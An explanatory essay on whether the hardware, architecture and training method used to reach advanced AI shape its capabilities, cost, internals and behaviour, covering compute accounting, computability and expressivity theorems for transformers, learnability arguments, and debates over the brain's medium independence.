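# Does the Route to Advanced AI Affect the Outcome, and How Does Computing Cost Choose the Route?

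## The question, the routes and the meaning of cost

Advanced AI is a loose name for machines that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. A route to advanced AI is a combination of hardware, design and training method, and engineers could try many such combinations. Most leading systems today share a route. They are transformers, a kind of neural network, and they run on digital chips and learn from very large amounts of data. People disagree about whether it matters that the field took this route, and their views range between two extremes.

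One extreme view is that every workable route ends in much the same system. Theory gives this some support, since any universal computer can in principle carry out whatever computation another can. In *noosphere89's shortform*, a running thread of notes, the pseudonymous forum writer noosphere89 writes that the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not matter if efficiency and the laws of thermodynamics did not matter, but concedes that they do. If routes differ, then, the difference has to come from the time, energy and money they require. Other people reach the same extreme view from experience, because everything that has worked in the past decade looks to them like a minor variant of one recipe, with data and computing power accounting for most of the results.

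At the other extreme is the view that the route determines the outcome. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, lean towards this view. They treat today's models as products of a particular history, which reflect the business models and training assumptions of the firms that made them, and they ask what abandoned projects reveal about alternatives. They also point out that AGI has no agreed definition, which is a difficulty for both extremes. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work and Google by cognitive tasks, so a route could lead to AGI under one definition but not the other.

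Any forecast of advanced AI has to assume something about whether the route affects the outcome. If all routes lead to the same outcome, forecasters can extrapolate how much computation the world can afford without guessing which design will win, and safety research on present models would keep its value whatever replaced them. If the route determines the outcome, forecasters have to predict the design before they can predict its capabilities, and much of what researchers know about one design could fail to apply to the next. There are also intermediate possibilities. For example, cost might select the route, and the route might then determine some features of the outcome but not others.

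### Networks and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, and passes on a result. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. Their values come from training, not from rules written by people. In training, the network produces outputs for a batch of examples. An algorithm then measures the error (the "loss"), works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Large training runs repeat this for weeks or months. Running the finished network is called inference.

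Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, over and over.

A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and carries forward a state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. It must finish token 499 before it can start token 500. The LSTM is the classic example. A transformer's central operation, attention, compares each token with the earlier ones and draws most heavily on the most relevant. Because a training text already exists in full, the transformer can process all its positions at once, but the arithmetic for full attention grows with the square of the text's length.

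In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or an automatic checker scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers usually apply it after next-token training. One use is to produce reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from such later training and from extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone.

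### Three levels of route, four senses of outcome

Routes can differ in substrate, architecture and training method. The substrate is the physical material and kind of machine that does the computing, so swapping digital chips for optical ones changes the substrate. The architecture is the network's fixed plan of which parts compute what, and in what order, so swapping a recurrent network for a transformer changes the architecture. Adding reinforcement learning changes the training method. Some proposals change nearly everything at once, such as whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed software model of a particular scanned brain.

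Someone can hold that the route is irrelevant at one level and decisive at another. noosphere89 also offers a "strong scaling conjecture" that any form of neural network would be enough for AGI once its scale, counted in synapses, came within a factor of ten of the human brain's. This conjecture is about architecture and leaves open whether the substrate matters. noosphere89 gives no evidence for it. The levels are not independent in practice, because an architecture can win by suiting the chips already on sale, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery.

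"Outcome" also has several meanings. It can mean capability, which is the tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It can mean cost and timing, or what the system takes to build and run and when it arrives. It can mean internal structure, which is the representations and procedures inside the network. Or it can mean behaviour, which is what the system does when someone uses it, including whether it does so safely. Capability and behaviour can easily differ, since a model that can write malicious code might not do so when asked.

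In a small experiment, two of these senses gave different results, because changing a network's architecture altered its internal structure but left its capability in place. The task was modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. A network can solve it by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles and reading off the result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that some networks do this, while others trained on the same task average the two points on the dial and work from the midpoint. (This can succeed because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre.) Which procedure appears depends on the network's width and on how strongly it uses attention, and the switch between the two is sharp. These are tiny networks on a toy task, so they show only that such a split can happen, not how often it happens in large models.

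### Counting the arithmetic

Computing cost is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Compute, in this sense, is a number of FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

A simple rule gives the compute needed to train a transformer. The usual reference is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the derivation takes three steps.

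- To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters, that makes about 2N FLOP.
- To learn from the token, the algorithm runs backwards through the network and computes two sets of corrections, one for the weights and one for the values that flowed between layers. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4N.
- The total is 6N per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND.

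Take Chinchilla, a language model from the laboratory DeepMind, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six smaller models, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimates. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the rule's constant. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, while two published counts are 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³. A quoted FLOP figure can therefore be off by a quarter even if no one has made a mistake.

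The rule ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically under 10% of total computation for the models it covered. But *CWM* (2025) derives an extra amount of computation per token that is proportional to text length. In a standard transformer, this extra amount equals 6N once the text has about twelve times as many tokens as the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For a width of 8,000, that is roughly 96,000 tokens. The rule also needs correcting for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, because N must then count only the parameters in use.

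Two models trained with equal compute can differ in capability, even when both are transformers from the same laboratory. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute, to within the accuracy of these counts, but Chinchilla is a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad examination-style test, over seven points better than Gopher, and did better on most other tests too. The two models also differed in some details of the training procedure, so size and data may not explain the whole difference in scores.

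Models trained with the same compute can also need different amounts of compute to run. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, so Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's compute per token. Training takes 6ND FLOP, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, which a hundred million users would reach in six weeks at a thousand tokens a day each.

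Developers who expect heavy use therefore have reason to use extra computation in training. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat more than Chinchilla. But it needs only about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla.

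Regulation has mostly focused on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that such thresholds don't count the compute used in inference. In its example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the objection still holds because a route can shift compute from training to use.

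### What a FLOP count leaves out

In 2017 Nvidia released a chip with a peak rate of 125 trillion operations per second. Running constantly at that rate, one chip would take about 149 years to complete Chinchilla's training run. Training at this scale is possible only if thousands of chips can share the work. A recurrent network may need no more FLOP than a transformer to train on a given text, but it must do many of them in sequence, and adding chips does not speed up those steps. Two architectures with the same FLOP count can therefore take very different amounts of time to train.

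Moving numbers also takes more energy than calculating with them. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energy figures for one generation of chips. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 210 femtojoules and adding them takes 110, while fetching 64 bits from the fast memory beside the processor takes 350,000. Those 64 bits hold four weights, so fetching each weight takes around 270 times as much energy as using it in one multiplication and one addition.

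Fetching weights from memory hardly slows training, since each fetched weight is used for thousands of tokens. During generation, each new token depends on the one before, so even a transformer must produce tokens in order, and for a single user it has to fetch all its weights again for every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) concludes that memory, not arithmetic, limits this phase. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, but hardware trends make it worse because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, the rate at which Nvidia's chips do 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over twenty years, peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the speed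 of links between chips 30-fold.

A route can have a low computing cost by one measure and a high one by another. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model in Patel and Singh's survey, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, so it needs the arithmetic of a 12.9-billion-parameter model but the memory of a 46.7-billion-parameter one. Ma and Patterson, of Google, hold that the cost of inference determines whether a model is economically viable. If they are right, ranking routes by training FLOP alone could put the wrong one first.

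### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the route matters, each suited to different questions. A mathematical proof can establish that two systems are able to compute the same things given unlimited time and memory, but not how much of either they would need in practice. Physical arguments can set a lower limit on the resources required, such as the energy per operation, but don't show how close engineers will get to it. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but their scale is limited. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* relied largely on small models and recommended using a tenfold increase in computing budget to train a model 5.5 times as big on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, using larger models and better-matched training schedules, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of a little over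 three. The historical record covers full-scale systems, but there is only one history, with no control group, and the record is incomplete because developers keep private much of how they build their leading systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates the study of general trends from the study of unique events that redirect them, and the dominance of the transformer could be an example of either. For routes that nobody has tried, the only evidence is forecasts, which are no better than their assumptions about what the untried machines would need.

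## Proofs of equivalence and the ideal conditions they need

The case for thinking that the route makes no difference begins with a result in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. He proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate every other if the other machine's rules are on its tape. A system is Turing complete if it can compute everything that a universal machine can. From there the argument takes four steps:

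1. Intelligent behaviour is computable, which means that some algorithm would produce it.
2. Any universal machine can run any algorithm.
3. Machines differ in the time, memory and energy they need, but these are details.
4. So the route does not affect the outcome.

The first premise may be the argument's least serious problem, although philosophers have mostly attacked it. Nobody has proved that every physical process is computable, and some philosophers deny that human thought is. But the argument only requires a machine that does what a mind does, even if it works differently from a brain. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, even van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who are severe critics of current AI, regard computation as a useful way to understand human cognition. The first premise also has a trivial proof for behaviour of limited length.

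A machine could hold written conversations of up to 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, by looking up its replies in a table. The table would have one entry for every possible transcript so far, containing the reply that a clever person would give at that point. Any computer can look up an entry in a table, so the clever person's side of the conversation is computable. But the table would be too large to build, because there are 27^1000, or roughly 10^1431, transcripts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

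By contrast, the language model Chinchilla fits into 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and it produces a reply to every one of those transcripts. Many of the replies would be poor, but a person can give good ones with an ordinary-sized brain, because conversation has structure that a compact procedure can exploit.

Within those 1,000 characters, the table and the clever person have the same capability, but they need vastly different resources and their internal workings have nothing in common. This weakens the third premise. Size is the table's only flaw as a way to match a person's conversation, so the resources a method needs are hardly a minor detail.

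### What imitation costs

Turing's result is about what a machine can compute, not how fast. One machine usually needs extra steps to imitate another, and the number depends on the machines. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) notes that a Turing machine with one tape can be quadratically slower than a machine with several, so a million steps could become a trillion.

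Other universal machines are much slower, and some are too slow to use. Marvin Minsky proved that two counters are enough to compute every computable function, even if the machine can only add one to a counter, subtract one or check for zero. But the user must supply the input n as 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, the counter starts at about 10^301, and just halving that number, one unit at a time, takes more than 10^301 steps.

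Universality also requires unlimited memory, which no physical machine has. A contributor to *paradigms for computation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a typical computer is therefore not Turing complete in the formal sense. The usual reply is that the same program would solve larger problems with more memory, and that people mean only this when they call a laptop universal. That is fair, but what the laptop can do at any moment still depends on how much memory its owner has bought.

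Universality means that every computer can compute the same things. It does not rule out radically different algorithms for general intelligence, although some people doubt for this reason that they exist. A machine that can run every algorithm can run several good ones for the same task. For example, a computer can sort a list by comparing every pair of items, or by sorting small pieces and merging them. The results are identical, but for a million items the first takes about 500 billion comparisons and the second about 20 million.

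People on the other side of this dispute expect the number of workable algorithms to depend on heat. They suppose that perhaps one to three algorithms for intelligence could scale up indefinitely on conventional chips, whose design is limited by waste heat. Reversible computing, a proposed kind of hardware that would give off far less heat, might then make others practical. A sceptic can answer that better hardware would just run the same algorithm faster, and nobody has the evidence to settle the question. Both sides can accept that any universal machine could run any of these algorithms, but they disagree about whether the computing resources each one needs affect which one people end up using.

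### Networks that can approximate anything

The universal approximation theorem supports the claim that a neural network's architecture does not matter. A network with a single layer of units between its input and output can match any continuous function as closely as desired. This holds if the inputs stay within a bounded range, the units respond to their inputs in a suitably non-linear way, and the layer can be as wide as necessary.

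The required width can make such a network impractical. A simple construction, which adds one more layer for simplicity, divides the range of each input into ten intervals and gives every combination of intervals its own group of units. Two inputs make 100 combinations. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels makes 10^784, so this network is another lookup table too large to build. Functions with helpful structure need far fewer units, and the number can depend heavily on the architecture.

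Even where the network is small enough to build, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not show how to find them from examples, and it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the range.

### Equivalence up to a constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on which universal machine runs the program, so two machines U and V can assign different complexities to the same string x. But someone can always write a program that makes U imitate V. If this program, a kind of compiler, is c bits long, then

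K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. The invariance theorem depends on c being the same for every x. If a string is complex enough, c is small compared with the string's complexity, so the choice of machine hardly matters.

Prediction has a similar guarantee. Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data so far and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. On a deterministic computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that switching machines therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant.

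The constant can be any size, though. For any string, however long, there is a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. There are also universal machines with no short programs. If a machine's shortest program is over a million bits long, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than a million errors. The theorem also leaves out running time. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal that nobody can build.

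Even this weak equivalence fails when a system has to act as well as predict. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent based on Solomonoff's predictor. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It combines all computable environments into a mixture ξ, giving each environment ν a weight, typically 2^(−K(ν)). It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ, where later rewards count for less. AIXI has no limits on time or memory, so if routes differed only because of resources, the choice of universal machine should not matter here.

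Leike and Hutter proved that it does matter. Their main construction takes any computable policy π, however foolish, such as doing nothing. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and that pays zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a universal machine whose mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ produce the same observations, so no observation can count against ν. Its share of the agent's belief stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% if ε is 0.01. The expected value of departing from π is then at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. AIXI therefore sticks to π for as long as π promises more than 0.01, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right. AIXI duly gets a third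 of the bits right and does worse than someone tossing a coin.

The two machines can produce completely different agents even when the constants for translating between them are small. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the machine with the bad mixture needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary machine's programs. For ε = 0.01, that is seven bits, which would be negligible in data compression. The compiler in the other direction has to include a description of π, but this is short if π is simple.

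Prediction and action differ because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. AIXI never departs from π, so it never learns that departing would have been harmless.

More exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, whose shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero on average, whichever machine defines its mixture. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

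The choice of machine also affects how agents rank. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by the reward an agent achieves across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal machine from AIXI's own. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They also proved that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a lookup table.

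Leike and Hutter chose these machines to produce bad behaviour and call them unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. So the result does not show that real agents behave like this, but it does refute the claim that all starting points become equivalent once resources are unlimited. In a neural network, the nearest thing to AIXI's initial weights is inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. A network that learns by trial and error also gets feedback only on the actions it tries, so its initial bias could persist in a similar way, though experiments would have to show whether it does.

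### Transformers under different assumptions

Whether a transformer is Turing complete depends on how precisely it stores its numbers, whether it can write out intermediate steps, and whether one network has to handle inputs of every length. Theorists have made different assumptions about these conditions, so transformers are Turing complete in some of their results and not in others. Many proofs also replace the soft attention of real transformers, which spreads its weight over many tokens, with hard attention, which puts all its weight on the best matches.

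Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, showed exactly which sets of strings a transformer with fixed precision and soft attention can recognise when it must answer without writing any steps. They also assumed that each position attends only to earlier ones, and their main result leaves out the usual encoding of positions. Such a network can check, for instance, whether an *a* occurred before a *b*. In general, it is equivalent to a finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left.

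This rules out some very easy tasks. One is telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of *a*'s, which requires a machine to switch back and forth between two states. Another is matching brackets, even when the nesting has a limited depth. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers generalised to longer strings with 100% accuracy on every task within the predicted class, but consistently made errors on tasks outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

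Recurrent networks don't have this limit. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that recurrent language models with fixed precision are equivalent to probabilistic finite-state machines that can return to earlier states. So on strings of unlimited length, two architectures with the same precision can differ in what they can compute. If the strings have a maximum length, the architectures differ instead in the computing resources they need. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can perform any such finite-state task on strings up to length n if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of n.

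Chain of thought makes transformers far more powerful because the text they write can serve as memory. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence for each token, but it can read back what it has written, much as a Turing machine reads its tape. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published a proof in 2021 that transformers are Turing complete. Nowak and colleagues call it seminal but point out that such proofs usually need symbols outside the original alphabet. Brösamle and Eckstein list it among proofs that often rely on hard attention and on precision that grows at least with the logarithm of the text's length.

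William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal gave a more efficient construction in 2024. As Brösamle and Eckstein summarise it, the transformer has constant depth and width, and it simulates t steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to t. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can therefore solve any problem a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. The proof uses hard attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of t.

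Under similar assumptions, recurrent networks and transformers become equivalent again. Nowak and colleagues showed that both can simulate any probabilistic Turing machine if they write out intermediate steps. The recurrent network's numerical precision has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, and the transformer's in proportion to the logarithm of that length. But real models store numbers at a fixed precision, usually 16 or 8 bits, however long the text is.

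Brösamle and Eckstein therefore proved a version for transformers closer to those in use, with soft attention and rounding. Their proof lets the network's depth and width increase with the logarithm of the length of the longest computation it must handle, and its parameter count with the cube of that logarithm. Ignoring constants, going from a billion steps to a trillion multiplies the number of parameters by only about 2.4. The required precision still grows, but so slowly that a common 16-bit format is enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

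The model can stay small, but the text it generates must grow with the number of steps in the computation. A trillion-step computation needs at least a trillion tokens, which would take over 300 years at 100 tokens per second. Full attention would further increase the computation needed for a text this long.

A model can shorten the text it works from by writing a summary, discarding everything else, and continuing from the summary. The text then needs to be only as long as the memory that the computation uses, though the total number of tokens still grows with the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models coped better with long texts,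 whereas going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits better with a theory that long computations require a larger network than with a theory that they require greater precision. But Brösamle and Eckstein stress that their theorems do not show that training will find the right weights. For example, transformers are hard to train on tasks that finite-state machines do easily.

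Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, set a stricter test, in which a single transformer must handle inputs of every length. They proved that no transformer with fixed precision can pass it, even with chain of thought. For example, any such transformer, whatever its parameters, will fail on some sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. Each extra "+ 1" changes the answer, but at fixed precision the numbers that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and the attention weights become so small that they round to zero.

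Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues proved that if the input has n tokens and the transformer has L layers, changing one token before the last changes the output by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

With two layers, this limit falls 500-fold between a thousand tokens and a million. Changing one digit of a sum can change the answer, so a network that must favour the right answer by a fixed margin will fail on a long enough sum. Researchers don't yet know whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete without such a margin.

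Adding external memory solves the problem. Qiao and colleagues define an agent in which one transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools move text in and out of a memory store. They prove that such agents are Turing complete even when their transformers have finite precision.

They then compared agents with single responses on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, using three language models. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. On short expressions, the agents were sometimes no better or worse, since each extra call to a model is another chance to make a mistake. The comparison also didn't hold compute equal, because an agent calls a model about twice for every operation.

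The two proofs from 2026 are compatible because Brösamle and Eckstein construct a different transformer for each maximum length, while Qiao and colleagues require a single transformer to handle any length. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory would not meet the second requirement either. Real tasks have limited length, so the first kind of result is more useful for comparing routes. The comparison then depends on how large the network and how long the text must be.

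### Whether training can find the algorithm

All these proofs concern what a network could do with the right weights. Developers have to find those weights by training, which might be impossible even for a route that is universal in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved something like this for human-like AI in general.

Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning. The learner receives samples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks an appropriate behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. They argue that an efficient method for this would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the solver receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. It is guaranteed that either some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better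 than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which is true. It could do so by using the efficient learning method to train a program on the samples, then checking whether the program beat chance. Theorists have shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem with an important condition. Learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". (Nobody has an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and most experts think none exists.) *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* claims more broadly in its abstract that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys". If that were right, every route that relies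 on learning from human data would have the same outcome, because all of them would fail.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the proof is about the wrong data. The informal statement of the problem takes its samples from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

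Guerzhoy adds that nothing in the mathematics is specific to humans. The same proof would show that no network can learn even to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, a task networks have done successfully since 2012.

This seems to defeat the proof as it stands. It does not show that human-level AI is learnable, nor does Guerzhoy claim that it does. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias. No learning method is sure to do better than another on an arbitrary problem, but one method can do far better on a particular problem. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose design makes it especially easy to train on natural images. If he is right, whether a task is learnable in practice can depend on the architecture, and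 therefore on the route.

The argument that the route is irrelevant therefore shows only that many different routes could produce the same behaviour, given enough time, memory and precision. It does not show that training on each route would find that behaviour, or that two networks that give the same answers would work alike inside or agree on new inputs.

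## Physical limits and whether the material matters

Two machines that can compute the same things may need very different amounts of energy, and proofs that they are equivalent don't account for this difference. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the brain uses little energy because it exploits the particular properties of living cells, and that human-like AI on digital hardware is therefore not feasible. If she is right, the material affects what an AI can do as well as how much energy it uses.

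### Medium independence in principle and in practice

Chirimuuta takes the term "medium independence" from the philosopher John Haugeland, who applied it to formal systems. A formal system consists of tokens and rules for manipulating them, and it is medium independent because people can build the same system from different materials. Morse code depends only on the contrast between short and long, so flashes of light, sounds or pencil marks can all carry it. Likewise, a digital computer needs parts with clearly distinct states, and nothing else about the parts affects its answers.

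Many philosophers extend this to the brain. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes their view that all computation is medium independent, so if the brain computes, all its computations must be too. Digestion, by contrast, depends on its medium.

Chirimuuta thinks this view confuses two meanings of "abstract" that Williams distinguishes in *Two senses of medium independence*. A Turing machine is abstract because it is a mathematical object, whereas a scientist's model of the brain is abstract because the scientist left things out. Engineers designed digital computers to implement formal systems, but the brain evolved without any such design. A good computational model of the brain therefore doesn't prove that the brain implements that model.

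Even if the brain does implement a formal system, Chirimuuta adds, this is of little interest if any other implementation would take "a data centre the size of Asia". She therefore proposes a stricter notion, practical medium independence. A system has it if some formal description of the system meets two conditions:

- **Feasibility:** people could implement the description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
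- **Completeness:** the description accounts for all the functional capacities that anyone has observed in the system.

In her view, digital computers pass this test because engineers could build machines from other components to do the same tasks, if somewhat less efficiently. For the brain, more complete models are less feasible. An artificial neural network is feasible but leaves out the chemistry that governs how real neurons learn. A model of every relevant molecule might be complete, but such simulations need so much computation that nobody can scale them up even to the circuit behind a single cognitive task. The brain is practically medium independent only if a description at some intermediate level of detail is both feasible and complete.

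### The resource argument

Neuroscientists do not know whether such a description exists. Chirimuuta's reason for expecting none has four steps:

1. Nervous systems are expensive, so evolution favoured cheap ways of handling information. The human brain accounts for about 20% of the energy that the body uses at rest.
2. The cheapest way to handle information in a given material is to use as many of its properties as possible.
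3. A description that can transfer to a fundamentally different material has to ignore most of those properties.
4. So evolution is unlikely to have produced a brain that has such a description.

For the second step she draws on a 1998 comparison of analogue and digital computation by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who showed that analogue machines can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components. She illustrates the difference with a person signalling with one arm. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but four bits if an observer can tell 16 angles apart. Signalling digitally, with only two positions, gives up three bits in return for reliability, because a slight wobble doesn't change the message. A digital computer must also use resources to keep irrelevant properties from interfering, for instance by running fans so that heat does not disturb its voltages.

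*The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024) makes the same point with a flock of sheep. Someone could send signals by confining the sheep to paths between electric fences. Any object that fits on the paths could replace the sheep, but the fences are expensive. Alternatively, the receiver could gradually learn to read the movements of free-roaming sheep. This needs no fences and can convey more, but replacing the sheep with goats would change the message.

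The biologist Michael Conrad argued in 1989 that a programmable computer must let its user change what it does without rebuilding it, so its behaviour cannot depend heavily on the quirks of its hardware. A brain often changes what it does by changing its physical structure. Conrad concluded that a programmable machine could be equivalent to the brain only if these physical changes had nothing to do with adaptive behaviour, which he thought unreasonable to expect.

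Chirimuuta also follows the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued in 2022 that energy requirements undermine the idea that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on. Even if thinking is computation, other materials might need too much energy to do it. Thagard's point is sound but limited, because it depends on how much more energy another material would need. A trillion times as much would rule the material out, but ten times as much would not.

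### How much detail a copy would need

Using more of a material's properties saves resources only up to a point. Analogue signals pick up noise, and suppressing it takes more resources as the required precision rises, so digital methods eventually become more efficient. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient systems would mix the two. Evolution has also produced a digital code. DNA stores hereditary information in four chemical letters, and cells use energy to correct errors when they copy it. A biologist can save the sequence in a computer file without losing a letter, although a cell still needs chemistry to act on it. So evolution could separate a code from the rest of its medium, despite the energy required, where reliability mattered enough.

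Chirimuuta accepts that brains need not be perfectly efficient. If they can waste some resources, we cannot infer from her resource argument how much detail matters. A brain that used 20 properties of each synapse would take far less computation to simulate than one that used 20,000, and her argument is compatible with both.

Simulations give some evidence that a lot of biological detail is dispensable. Chirimuuta cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, who simulated 45,000 neurons from one layer of the mouse visual cortex and then replaced the detailed neurons with very simple ones. The simplified model still reproduced many of the measured responses to images, though its numbers matched the experiments less closely. For these responses, the pattern of connections seems to matter more than the inner workings of each cell. But the study did not test learning, one of Chirimuuta's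 main examples of a process that depends on the chemistry the model leaves out.

Other philosophers object to the way she frames the question. Zoe Drayson agrees that the physical properties of neurons affect how the brain processes information, but argues that computation is by definition the implementation of a formal system, so it is as medium independent in neurons as in electronics. Gualtiero Piccinini adds that artificial networks have successfully modeled the visual system, which he takes as a sign that neural computation does not depend on its medium. Defenders of this position can also say that efficiency belongs to a particular implementation, not to the computation itself. They need not accept that properties which carry no information are wasted, since a machine would fail without the insulation on its wires even though the insulation encodes nothing.

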